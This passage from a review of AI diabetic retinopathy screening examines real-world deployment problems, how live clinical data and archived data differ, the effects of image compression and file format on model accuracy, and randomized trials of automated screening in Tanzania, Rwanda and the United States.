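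After the fieldwork, Google began holding design workshops with nurses, potential camera operators and retinal specialists at future sites. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that this work should have come before deployment, because nurses and patients could have warned the developers about the problems. The criticism is fair for lighting and internet speed, since a trial run at a few clinics would probably have exposed both problems. But Okolo acknowledges that the researchers had also done fieldwork before they installed the system. Early visits are of limited use if the developers have already decided how the model handles poor photographs.

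Widner and colleagues at Google described the company's wider experience with the system, called ARDA, in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. By then it had screened more than 200,000 patients. Google's own summary, *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, lists five lessons. For development, the lessons are that the quality and diversity of training data matter more than their volume, and that a project needs designers, clinicians and legal experts as well as AI specialists. For use in clinics, they are that good results in controlled tests may not carry over, that developers should fit the software to people's work, and that someone has to monitor it after launch because patients and conditions change.

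The first two of these clinical lessons closely match the Thai findings, while the third goes beyond what eight months of observation could establish. Google adds that introducing AI sometimes led clinics to change how they scheduled and educated patients, and that the best use was not always the one the developers had expected. The summary is useful as testimony from experienced developers, but it gives no figures, so it cannot show how common the problems were.

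### How much weight the observations can bear

The Thai fieldwork is much better evidence about causes than about the size of their effects. All eleven clinics used the software, so there was no comparison group to show whether it increased the number of people screened or got them to a specialist sooner. The clinics were in only two provinces, and clinics elsewhere may have better rooms and connections. The researchers interviewed staff rather than patients, so they heard patients' complaints only second-hand.

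Some of the extra work may also have come from the research itself. Staff at Australian clinics told Scheetz and colleagues that their main difficulty with a similar system was recruiting patients and obtaining consent, which routine screening would largely avoid. The staff found the software easy to use and liked its immediate reports, but some knew little about eye disease and lacked confidence explaining abnormal results to patients.

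Six of the Thai study's seven authors worked for Google, according to Experientia's *Google Health’s human-centred observational study on AI’s real-world problems*. Nurses may have been reluctant to criticize the system in front of its developer's staff, so their complaints are more persuasive than the praise. An example of the praise is Beede's remark to MIT Technology Review that one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own was "unstoppable" with the tool.

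Three of the 18 studies of staff attitudes that Tran and colleagues reviewed deployed no software, so their participants could only judge the idea of it. Beede and colleagues, by contrast, could watch what nurses did when a photograph failed, which few people would predict accurately in a questionnaire.

### What patients at Johns Hopkins expected

In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Rustam, Xie and colleagues (2026) screened 100 people with diabetes at Johns Hopkins eye clinics, using a handheld camera with AEYE-DS, then read them an 18-question survey. Ninety-two were satisfied with the screening, and 76 were comfortable with AI as part of an eye examination.

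Fewer accepted the role the product is designed for. Only 31 agreed that the screening could replace a doctor's visit, and 83 would trust AI more if a doctor supervised it. Ninety-four believed doctors would always be responsible for the diagnosis, even if AI evaluated the scans. AEYE-DS is autonomous, so a patient with this belief could easily assume a doctor had checked a negative result. Clinics that use such systems need to tell patients plainly that nobody has looked at the photograph.

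Some answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. About 61 percent of participants preferred getting results sooner with AI, but 64 percent preferred a human-led program even if they had to wait longer, so at least a quarter must have agreed with both statements. In Keel and colleagues' Australian study, by contrast, most patients preferred automated screening.

Trust also varied by race and ethnicity. Eighteen of 24 Hispanic participants said they would trust the AI's results as much as a health professional's, compared with 14 of 31 White and 5 of 20 Black participants. These groups are small, and Rustam and colleagues treat the differences as exploratory. Members of the research team asked the questions aloud, which may have encouraged polite answers. Optomed and AEYE Health supplied the camera, and one researcher had received personal fees from Optomed.

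The choice of clinic matters more for interpreting the results, because everyone surveyed was already attending an eye clinic and had dilated pupils for a routine examination. Autonomous screening is mainly for people who do not attend eye clinics, and they might answer differently if the alternative were no eye examination at all.

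## Why live data differ less from stored data for images than for patient records

Retinopathy software has usually been somewhat less accurate in clinics than on stored images. IDx-DR, for instance, detected about 97 percent of cases on stored images and 87 percent in its US trial. Differences in patients, photographers and reference standards can all cause such a drop. Accuracy can also fall if the data a model receives in the clinic differ from what researchers later find in the archive for the same patient on the same day.

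Ötles, Oh and colleagues (*Mind the Performance Gap*, 2021) called this last cause infrastructure shift and measured it in a model that predicts hospital infections from patient records. They wrote that the infrastructure difference between development and deployment is "minimal" in retinopathy screening, because the systems work mostly on images.

They did not test the remark. They cited the IDx-DR trial, Keel and colleagues' Australian pilot and Bellemo and colleagues' study of Zambian photographs, none of which set out to compare live files with archived ones. The Zambian study used no live files. The reasoning is still good, and the way hospital records change over time explains why.

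### How a record changes after the fact

A fundus photograph is complete once the camera has taken it. Five years later, a researcher with the original file can give the model the same pixels it would have received that day, even if a better grader has since changed the diagnosis.

Hospital records keep changing. Suppose a model scores every patient at 7 a.m. For one patient, its input includes an antibiotic order that a doctor placed at 6 a.m. and will cancel at 9, before the patient takes any. The input lacks the temperature that a nurse took at 5 a.m., because the nurse will enter it at the end of the shift, with the original time. It includes a blood result from the laboratory, but the flag that marks the result as abnormal will not appear until the afternoon.

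A researcher who extracts the same morning's data from the archive a year later finds no antibiotic, a temperature timed at 5 a.m. and an abnormal result. The timestamps do not show that this information was unavailable to the model. Ötles and colleagues describe all three kinds of change.

Diagnosis codes are an extreme case. Hospital coders usually enter them for billing after the patient has gone home, and the codes do not show when a doctor made the diagnosis, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a 2025 practical guide. Yet Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, found that 40.2 percent of published models that predict events during a hospital stay used such codes as inputs.

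Ramadan and colleagues also trained models on these codes to predict death in hospital. The models were very accurate, but the most important codes included those for brain death and palliative care. A live model would not have those codes in time, and if it did, the prediction would be of little use to a doctor. Stored records can therefore make a model look better than it could be in use. An unaltered photograph does not cause this problem because it cannot contain a diagnosis made after it was taken.

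### The Michigan infection model

Ötles and colleagues studied a model that estimates each day, for every adult inpatient at University of Michigan Health, the risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The inputs are 8,070 yes-or-no features covering demographics, medical history, laboratory results, vital signs, medications and the wards where the patient has stayed. The researchers trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017.

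The training data came from a research warehouse. Each night the hospital copies most of its record system into a reporting database, and a second process moves the data into the warehouse. An entry usually takes a day to a week to arrive, which is too late for daily predictions about patients still in the hospital.

The team therefore built a second route for live use. It fetched current medications, vital signs and ward locations with a delay of less than eight hours, the length of a typical nursing shift, but still took most of the patient's history from the warehouse. The warehouse route identified inpatients by patient-type codes, which can change during a stay, while the live route used the hospital's census of occupied beds.

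The model ran silently from July 10, 2020, to June 30, 2021, covering 26,864 hospital stays and 188 infections. The researchers compared its performance with the same period a year earlier, when there were 157 infections in 25,341 stays. They had extracted the earlier data through the research route.

The researchers defined the performance gap as the model's score on the retrospective data minus its score on the live data. This gap combines the effects of two changes, the year and the route used to extract the data. To separate these effects, they waited until the warehouse had caught up and then extracted the live year again through the research route, which gave them three sets of results.

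| Period | Route | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Research | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–2021 | Research | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–2021 | Live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

Call the AUCs in the three rows A, B and C. The gap is A − C, and adding and subtracting B does not change it:

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

The first bracket compares two years through one route, so it measures temporal shift, the effect of changes in patients and care. The second compares two routes for the same hospital stays, so it measures infrastructure shift. The numbers are:

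0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The temporal part is negative because the model ranked patients slightly better in the second year, despite the pandemic. Getting the data through the live route lowered the model's performance by 0.016, more than the whole gap.

These differences are small and could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, which includes zero, and the infrastructure part was not statistically significant either. In the abstract, the researchers attribute the gap primarily to infrastructure shift, which is the best estimate but not an established result. They resampled each data set independently when calculating the intervals. The live and research data for 2020–2021 describe the same stays, so resampling them in pairs would probably have given a narrower interval for the infrastructure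 part.

The split could also depend on which year's data went through both routes. The researchers used the newer year because the live route did not exist in 2019. If the live route lowered performance more in one year than in the other, using the older year would have given a different split.

### Calibration went the other way

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. It worsened by about 0.026 between the first and third rows of the table, with 0.023 due to the change of year and 0.003 to the change of route.

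Ötles and colleagues describe the model's calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, as fair in both years, but this seems generous. Only 0.7 percent of patients in the live year became infected, so predicting a 0.7 percent risk for everybody would have given a Brier score of about 0.007 (lower is better), compared with the model's 0.189. The model's scores were much too high to read as probabilities, partly because the researchers used each patient's highest score during the stay.

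Because so few patients had infections, the Brier score mostly reflects how high uninfected patients' scores are. The temporal effect therefore means that these scores rose from one year to the next. If a hospital uses a fixed cut-off, more uninfected patients will cross it. At a cut-off the researchers had set on data from 2018–2019, the PPV fell from 3.6 to 2.6 percent, even though infections were slightly more common in the live year.

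### Which live data were wrong

Of the 8,070 features, 6,178 (77 percent) differed at least once between the live and research data, but only 1,612 (20 percent) differed on more than 1 percent of patient-days. The correlation between live and research risk scores was 0.9.

Some of the largest differences between live and research scores came from outages. The live feed failed on 10 of the 356 days, and the model produced no scores on those days. In 46 hospital stays, the patient's highest live score differed from the highest research score by more than 0.5. In 41 of those stays, the patient had been in the hospital during many of the failed days.

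To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers replaced one group of live features at a time with the warehouse version and recalculated the AUC. They did this for the first half of the live period, when the AUC was 0.769.

| Features replaced with warehouse values | AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medications in the previous 90 days | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medications in the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
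| Ward locations in the current stay | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Past diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

Medication history had the largest effect, although one would expect it to be settled by the time a patient is admitted. When patients had left the hospital only days earlier, their recent entries had not yet reached the warehouse, so the live route had to combine two sources. It also had to use codes that hospital staff could still change to identify which earlier visits were inpatient stays.

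Replacing a live value with the warehouse value can raise the AUC even if the live value was not a mistake, because the warehouse value may include a correction made after the prediction was due. In that case, the archived data overstated how well the model could perform live, and no engineering could recover the difference.

Ötles and colleagues distinguish problems they could fix from those they could only avoid. The record system supplied the same ward locations for the live and stored data, but each set was processed differently, so using the same code for both would remove the discrepancy. Cancelled medication orders are harder to handle because the order existed when the model ran. The team switched to records of medications that nurses had given, which appear later but change less.

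A more general solution would be for the hospital to keep a copy of its database as it stood at each moment, so that researchers could train on what a live model would have received. Ordinary record systems overwrite old values because clinicians need the current ones.

The hospital later used a model of this kind to guide infection prevention (Tang, Shepard and colleagues, 2025, *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI*). The model's accuracy on live data was good, with an AUC of 0.822 for patients admitted in 2021. Doctors prescribed less of three antibiotics that raise the risk of infection, but the infection rate hardly changed, going from 5.76 to 5.65 per 10,000 patient-days.

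### Newer measurements of record models

Live tests of other record models have often shown a similar or larger drop in performance. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) silently ran 12 models that predict laboratory results at Stanford, and the models generally performed worse live than in retrospective estimates. The team also notes that a silent run can expose a flaw in how researchers selected patients, such as an exclusion rule that depends on information available only after the prediction.

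A recent example of late data comes from London. Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a machine learning model*, built two models to predict which patients would need intensive care after planned surgery. The smaller model used routine data such as laboratory results and the type of operation, and the larger one added information from booking and preoperative assessment forms. Over three weeks of silent running in 2024, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.88 for the smaller model and from 0.92 to 0.88 for the larger one.

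The booking and assessment data were 85 to 95 percent complete in the archive but only 45 to 55 percent complete in live use, apparently because staff filled in much of the information later. As a result, the smaller model forecast the number of beds better at all three hospital sites in live use, even though the larger model had done at least as well at all three on stored data.

The existing booking system also performed worse in live use. It had identified 80 percent of the patients who went to intensive care on stored data, but only 61 percent in live use a day before surgery. Model drift cannot explain this drop because the system used no machine learning. Late entries probably account for much of it, although the live test included only 81 intensive care patients and the admission rate was lower than in the stored data (11.4 percent compared with 16.5). Hunter and colleagues did not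 extract the data for the live weeks again from the archive, so they could not separate the causes of the loss as the Michigan team did.

The causes of other recent results are harder to identify. *From prediction to practice* (2026) reports that the AUC of a model for predicting missed MRI appointments fell from 0.65 in validation to 0.61 in a 13-month silent test. The researchers attribute part of the fall to a changing mix of appointments. Prostate scans, for example, made up 2 to 3 percent of the total during training and 5 percent during the test. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled outside tests of models sold by Epic, a large vendor of record systems. Epic's end-of-life model had an AUC of 0.76 in these tests, compared with 0.89 in the company's own figures. The tests took place in different hospitals, so differences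 in patients and local practice may explain as much of the gap as data handling does.

Models that use patient records can keep their accuracy on live data. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) reports a six-month silent run of a model that predicts whether children will have a short or long hospital stay. The model was right 77.6 percent of the time on average, consistent with the retrospective test.

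Temporal and infrastructure shift can also be hard to separate. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, 2025) examined records from a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. A major source of change was the switch from one version of the international diagnosis codes to the next, and models that predicted death in the hospital did worse across the switch. Although the switch changed how the hospital recorded diseases, the Michigan formula would count it as temporal shift, because the new codes would appear in both the research and the live data.

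### From the camera to the model

Image systems avoid most of these problems, but a photograph can still change before it reaches the model. The camera usually compresses it, a clinic's computer may compress it again or convert it to another format, and the screening software crops and shrinks it. If any of these steps differs between the archive and the live system, the model receives different pixels from the same photograph.

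Yip, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems*, compressed photographs from Singapore's screening program to smaller file sizes to test the effect on accuracy. The patients, diagnoses, model and operating point stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from the compression.

| File size | AUC for referable DR | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
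|---|---|---|---|
| 350 KB (original) | 0.936 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| 300 KB | 0.921 | 85.9 | 92.5 |
| 250 KB | 0.900 | 83.5 | 88.8 |
| 200 KB | 0.896 | 85.6 | 85.3 |
| 150 KB | 0.891 | 90.5 | 72.4 |

The drop in AUC was statistically significant by 250 KB. At first the software mainly missed more disease, probably because compression blurred small hemorrhages into the background. At 150 KB it caught as much disease as before but flagged 27.6 percent of eyes without referable DR, up from 8.1 percent. In one healthy eye that Yip and colleagues examined, the software had reacted to blocky compression patterns that were not obvious to a person looking at the photograph.

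A clinic with a slow connection has good reason to compress its files. In Thailand, each photograph took at least a minute to upload, so smaller files would have shortened the queue. According to Yip and colleagues, UK guidelines recommend keeping retinal photographs at 400 KB or more, and even the original files in their experiment were smaller than that.

Compression might also explain why the Chinese system CARE lost sensitivity and gained specificity when it moved to community health centers. Reducing file size from 350 to 300 KB had a milder effect in the same direction, but the CARE study did not compare its files with the earlier ones.

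Other kinds of medical image seem to tolerate compression better. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* (2026), a network that detects wrist fractures was still about 90 percent accurate after compression reduced the files by 70 percent. *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency* (2026) reports that moderate compression changed the analysis of lung cancer slides by less than 2 percent. Retinal software may be more sensitive to compression because the earliest signs of DR are small.

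Shrinking a photograph also discards fine detail. *Diabetic Retinopathy Classification using Downscaling Algorithms and Deep Learning* (2026), which describes a system that reduces every retinal image to 600 by 600 pixels, treats the choice of shrinking method as crucial because of this loss. A developer who uses one shrinking method in research and another in the product creates an infrastructure shift, even if the clinic sends perfect files.

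### When a file format broke an image model

An image model had the largest infrastructure shift in these studies. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a network that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts whether a blockage will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on stored images. In a silent run on 523 kidneys at a Toronto hospital, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney as blocked.

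The team first suspected that the cause was a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had a blockage on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The researchers then noticed that the stored images were JPEGs and the live ones were PNGs. When they saved the live images as JPEGs before running the original model, the AUC rose to 0.84.

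The Michigan formula splits the total gap of 0.40 into 0.34 from the file format and 0.06 from patients and other differences, if the re-saved images stand in for the archive's version of the live data. The file format effect was about 20 times the infrastructure effect in Michigan. PNG compression loses no information, so the live images were probably no worse than the stored ones. The model had presumably learned to rely on traces that JPEG compression leaves.

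Even after the repair, the original cut-off no longer worked well. Sensitivity was 99 percent, but specificity was 26 percent, compared with 69 percent on the stored images. The model could again rank the kidneys, but its scores were still too high for that cut-off.

This case contradicts any general claim that infrastructure shift is minimal for images. A single faulty step had affected every image, so the failure was obvious in a silent run and could be fixed with one change. In the Michigan patient records, by contrast, the errors were spread over thousands of features, and some came from the normal way staff fill in records. For images, then, the difference between stored and live data is largely avoidable, but developers have to check for it.

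IDx-DR avoids much of this risk because it works with a single camera model and sends the photographs straight to the company's server. A health service that connects many cameras to one system through its own network has much less control.

Common standards for exchanging retinal images and clinical data would help. DICOM, the standard that hospitals use for X-rays and scans, defines a format for eye photographs, so Yuan and Lee may have overstated the problem when they wrote in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* that eye care had no such standards as of 2022. But clinics and camera makers do not have to use DICOM, and work on a standard way to handle the output of AI models was still under way. Without common practice, each new clinic can introduce a new conversion step.

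### Differences that arise before the file exists

Many of the differences between retinopathy studies come from image capture, including the camera, the lighting and the use of eye drops, rather than from infrastructure. No later step can restore what the camera did not capture. Differences in image capture and in infrastructure can look the same in a table of results.

*Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues, 2022) compared cameras using 19,408 archived photographs from Thailand's national program. For each camera, the table shows the share of photographs that specialists judged ungradable and the software's accuracy on the rest.

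| Camera | Megapixels | Ungradable (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowa Nonmyd | 2 | 43 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| Kowa Nonmyd α-DIII | 8 | 19 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 10 | 15 | 97.9 | 93.7 |
| Kowa Nonmyd WX | 12 | 6 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Kowa VX 10α | 12.3 | 14 | 98.7 | 93.3 |
| Kowa VX 20 | 15 | 12 | 91.9 | 96.9 |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 16 | 28 | 94.6 | 98.2 |
| Nidek AFC 210 | 18 | 22 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

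Accuracy on gradable photographs varied fairly little between cameras. The lowest sensitivity, 89.7 percent, has a confidence interval from 75.8 to 97.1 percent, so it may not reflect a real weakness. The share of ungradable photographs varied much more, from 6 to 43 percent. Resolution alone does not explain this, because the two cameras with the highest resolution had a larger share of ungradable photographs than several with lower resolution.

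Each camera photographed different patients, probably in different clinics, so the study cannot separate the effect of the camera from that of the room, the operator or the patients' age. Patients with ungradable photographs were on average eight years older than the others. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that photographing the same patients with every camera would be a better test. They also conclude that the software outperformed human graders on every camera for both gradable and ungradable images, but their figures show that the graders had higher sensitivity on ungradable images from two of the eight cameras.

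Yip and colleagues were better able to isolate some effects of image capture. In the Singapore photographs, using one picture of each eye instead of two lowered the AUC from 0.936 to 0.908 because some lesions lay outside the single picture. In a separate group of studies, the AUC was 0.918 for eyes that had undergone cataract surgery and 0.833 for eyes with their natural lens, which is often cloudy in older people. Changing the type of neural network had much less effect, with AUCs between 0.936 and 0.944.

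Live and stored data can also differ in patient mix and reference standard, and these differences probably explain more of IDx-DR's lower sensitivity than any change to its image files. In Thailand, the rejected images were mainly a problem with image capture, and the slow uploads were a problem with transmission.

The Michigan method could in principle divide a retinopathy system's performance gap into the parts due to path, capture, patients and reference standard. Researchers would need a series of data sets in which only one of these factors changed at each step, but the retinopathy trials changed several at once.

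The advantage of images also depends on the image being the only input. A screening product that added blood sugar results or past treatment from the patient's record would be affected by late and corrected entries, and would need the same checks as the Michigan model.

### How to measure the effect for retinal images

The missing experiment would run the same version of the model on the same photographs twice, first live and then from the archive. During routine screening, the clinic would save each file exactly as the model received it, together with the result. Some months later, researchers would retrieve the photographs from the clinic's archive in the usual way and run the model again.

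A fixed model should give the same score for the same pixels. If it scores an image live and again from storage, any meaningful difference between the scores would therefore come from how the image reached the model, because the patient, the camera and the moment of capture would be identical. Researchers could then trace the cause by comparing the files' sizes, formats and dimensions.

The first stage would not need a diagnosis, because researchers could count the patients whose result changed from referral to no referral, or the reverse. If none of 1,000 patients' results changed, the true rate of change would probably be below 0.3 percent, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval. If some did change, specialists would need to examine only those patients to find out which path was right more often.

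The clinic would have to keep rejected photographs as well as the final ones. Many archives may store only the last attempt, which would leave out the cases where the live system performed worst. The clinic would also have to count failed uploads separately, as in Michigan, because a patient whose photograph never arrives has no live score to compare. Researchers should repeat the test whenever the camera or software changes, since an update can alter how files are saved.

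None of the prospective retinopathy studies appears to have published this comparison, and the 2025 and 2026 studies of live performance described above looked at models that use patient records. The comparison would require little beyond storage and computing time, and trials already collect much of the necessary data. In the IDx-DR trial, for example, an outside company held both the images and the software's results.

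## Randomized trials of automated screening

Randomized trials can show whether automated screening leads more people with diabetes to be screened, see a specialist or get treatment, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything but the screening, including how far people live from a hospital. Accuracy studies cannot show this, since those steps also depend on travel, money, clinic capacity and what staff tell patients.

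A rise in attendance is hard to interpret without random assignment. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) describe a US study in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*. Within a year, 55.4 percent of patients referred after screening with EyeArt saw an eye doctor, compared with 18.7 percent of patients in earlier records. But the researchers had also phoned the newer patients to book appointments, and the earlier patients had received a routine referral without any screening result, so it is unclear how much of the gain the software caused.

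The table lists five randomized trials with results.

| Place | Comparison group | Outcome | Automated screening | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | Human grading, result by phone weeks later | People with referable disease who attended an eye clinic within 8 weeks | 35.9% | 18.2% |
| Rwanda | Result 3–5 days later, after human grading | Referred people who attended | 51.5% | 39.6% |
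| United States, ages 8–21 | Referral to an eye care provider | Diabetic eye examination completed within 6 months | 100% | 22% |
| Bangladesh | Specialist sees every patient | Diabetes visits completed per specialist hour | 1.59 | 1.14 |
| Hong Kong | Referral of every suspected case | Share of DME referrals that were false | 24.1% | 69.1% |

### The Tanzanian trial

The largest of these trials appeared in *The Lancet Global Health* in October 2026. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) ran it with the Kilimanjaro Christian Medical Centre, the area's referral hospital, and enrolled 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Among those with referable diabetic retinopathy, 35.9 percent of the automated group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2 percent of the standard group, according to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving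 eye care* (2026). Those who attended went an average of 10.9 days after the photographs in the automated group and 36.9 days after in the standard group.

Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues (2024) had set out the design in advance in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*. Everyone received eye drops and had two photographs taken of each eye, and a sealed envelope determined each person's group. In the automated group, a Singaporean system called SELENA+ graded the photographs immediately. A staff member then gave the patient the result and explained what diabetic retinopathy is, how it can damage sight and that safe, effective treatments exist. In the standard group, a trainee ophthalmologist graded the photographs later at the referral hospital, and patients who needed to attend were told by phone or text message, typically after two to four weeks.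 The counselling followed the same script in both groups.

Patients and screening staff inevitably knew who was in which group, but the research assistant who recorded attendance did not. Charities, not the software's maker, paid for the trial. The team chose SELENA+ because it was the only system they reviewed that had regulatory approval, worked offline and with different cameras, and had been tested in an African population (the Zambian study by Bellemo and colleagues).

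Two graders from the English screening program read every photograph to decide who had referable disease, and a third settled disagreements. The attendance figures count everyone these graders judged to need a referral, including people whom the software or the trainee had wrongly cleared. Those people had no reason to attend, and they rightly count as failures. The definition of referable disease also included people with ungradable photographs, some of whom may have had cataracts rather than DR.

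The planners expected 22.5 percent of participants to have referable disease, or about 267 people per group. If they were right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of 17.7 percentage points runs from roughly 10 to 25 points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference, though the true benefit could be noticeably smaller or larger. At that prevalence, a program would have to screen about 25 people to get one more person with referable disease to the clinic within eight weeks.

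Attendance was still low, and nearly two thirds of people with referable disease in the automated group did not reach a specialist in time to be counted. Before the trial, 42 percent of people the program referred had attended, and the planners hoped to raise this to 56 percent. Even the automated group fell short of the old figure, probably in part because that figure covered only people who had been told to attend. The researchers also changed the entry rules in January 2024, ten months into enrollment, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2023). They began recruiting in the neighboring Arusha region and excluded people who already attended the eye clinic or had had an eye examination in the past year. Both changes would tend to lower attendance, but equally in the two groups.

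### Speed, counselling or software

The automated and standard groups differed in how the photographs were read, when patients got their results and whether they heard them face to face. The trial tested these changes together. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* says the way patients received their results may partly explain the difference in outcomes.

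More accurate grading could also have contributed. If SELENA+ found 92 percent of the people with referable disease, about its sensitivity per eye in Zambia, and the people it wrongly cleared did not attend, then 39 percent of those it correctly referred went to the clinic. For grading alone to explain the whole gap, the trainees would have had to find only about 47 percent of cases. That is unlikely but possible, since the weakest of the regional graders in Thailand found 41 percent. The protocol provides for measuring attendance among everyone referred and the sensitivity of both readers, which together would show how much accuracy mattered.

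The slow result also left the standard group less time to attend. The eight weeks began at screening, so someone who got a phone call after four weeks had only four weeks left. Cleland and colleagues chose eight weeks because a shorter period would have favored the automated group even more, and because later visits are harder to attribute to screening. This is a sensible compromise, but some people in the standard group may have attended in week nine or ten. A count at six months would show whether immediate results bring in people who would never have come or mainly lead people to come sooner.

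Most of the difference in waiting time may also come from the wait for the result. If people in the standard group received their results after two to four weeks, those who attended did so an average of 9 to 23 days later, compared with 10.9 days in the automated group. These averages exclude everyone who did not attend, so they compare two self-selected groups of patients.

To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need a control group in which a trained person reads the photographs in the clinic and immediately gives the patient the result and advice. If attendance was the same in both groups, the benefit would come from fast results and personal contact. The software would still be valuable where there are too few graders to put one in each clinic, but a program that could afford on-site graders would not need it to raise attendance.

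Separating the effect of speed from that of counselling would take another comparison. All patients could receive the general advice in person at screening, before anyone knew their result, and researchers could then randomly assign them to get the result immediately or weeks later. Leigh and colleagues call for factorial trials, which combine such comparisons by varying each component independently. The Tanzanian design tests whether the whole package works better than the existing service, but it is of little help to a program that wants to adopt only part of the package.

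### Immediate results in Rwanda

An earlier trial in Rwanda came closer to testing speed alone. Mathenge, Whitestone and colleagues (2022) screened 827 people with software called Cybersight AI, then randomized the 275 it flagged for referral. One group of 136 received their results immediately in a color-coded report. The other 139 received theirs by text message and phone call three to five days later, after human grading.

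In the immediate group, 51.5 percent attended, compared with 39.6 percent in the delayed group. Because the software had flagged everyone in both groups, its accuracy cannot explain the difference. But the form of the message also differed between the groups, so Leigh and colleagues slightly overstate their finding when they say the trial isolated the effect of timing.

The evidence is also fragile. The odds ratio was 1.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.00 to 2.61 and a p-value of 0.048. If one fewer person in the immediate group had attended, the p-value would have been about 0.06. The confidence interval for the difference in attendance runs from almost zero to nearly 24 percentage points.

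The gain in Rwanda was smaller than in Tanzania, as one might expect when the comparison group waits days instead of weeks. But the trials also measured different outcomes in different health systems, and their confidence intervals overlap substantially. The Rwandan trial counted attendance by everyone the software referred, including false alarms, over a follow-up that Leigh and colleagues list as 12 months.

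### Young people in the United States

The trials in Tanzania and Rwanda concerned what happens after screening. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) report the ACCESS trial, which studied whether people get screened at all. They enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a pediatric diabetes center. Staff examined 81 of them with IDx-DR during the visit. The other 83 received a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered.

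All 81 people in the automated group completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22 percent) in the referral group within six months. The analysis left out one person who had joined another eye study by mistake. The design made a large difference nearly inevitable, because participants in the automated group had agreed to take part and were already in the building. The trial shows how many people miss screening when it requires a second appointment. Taking photographs in the same clinic and sending them to a human reader elsewhere would also have removed that appointment, though patients would have waited for the result. Wolf and colleagues recommend comparing the two approaches in future research.

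The trial's other main result needs more caution. The software reported disease in 25 people, 16 of whom (64 percent) then saw an eye care provider. The paper compares this with 22 percent of the referral group. But the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the referral group had only been told to get a routine check. Randomization does not make these two groups comparable, because the 25 were selected by their screening results.

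Among all randomized participants, however, 16 of 81 in the automated group (20 percent) made a follow-up visit after a positive result, and 18 of 83 in the referral group (22 percent) saw a provider. Automated screening therefore did not send more people to eye doctors. But the people it sent had tested positive, rather than being referred without a test, which is a better use of appointments if the results are right.

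Many of the positive results were probably wrong. Judged against a retina specialist's review of the photographs, the software had an estimated sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 78.9 percent. At those rates, only ten of the 25 positive results among 81 people would be correct, and 15 would be false alarms. None of the 18 people examined in the referral group had disease, but at a prevalence of about 12 percent that would happen by chance nearly one time in ten. A larger trial would be needed to show that automated screening finds more disease in young people, for whom IDx-DR does not have FDA clearance.

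A trial in California should show whether the same approach works for adults in community clinics. Diaz, Seifert and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*. The trial takes place at two clinics of San Ysidro Health, which serves patients who often lack insurance or transport, and compares EyeArt with referral to an eye specialist. Both groups get health education and help with booking appointments. The main outcome is whether patients complete screening within 90 days.

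No results from the trial appear to have been published as of early December 2026. A copy of its registry entry, Tundra Space's *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence*, lists a completion date of April 30, 2026, and an enrollment of 548. The protocol called for 722 people in the analysis, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the screening rate from 59 to 69 percent. With 548 people, the chance of detecting that increase would be about 69 percent.

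The shortfall may not matter for the main outcome. Staff photograph patients in the EyeArt group at the first study visit, so nearly all of them should complete screening, as in ACCESS. The number of people diagnosed with DR in each group, which the researchers will count after 180 days, will be more informative. A smaller sample is a bigger problem for that outcome because far fewer people have DR than need screening.

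### Pooled estimates of attendance

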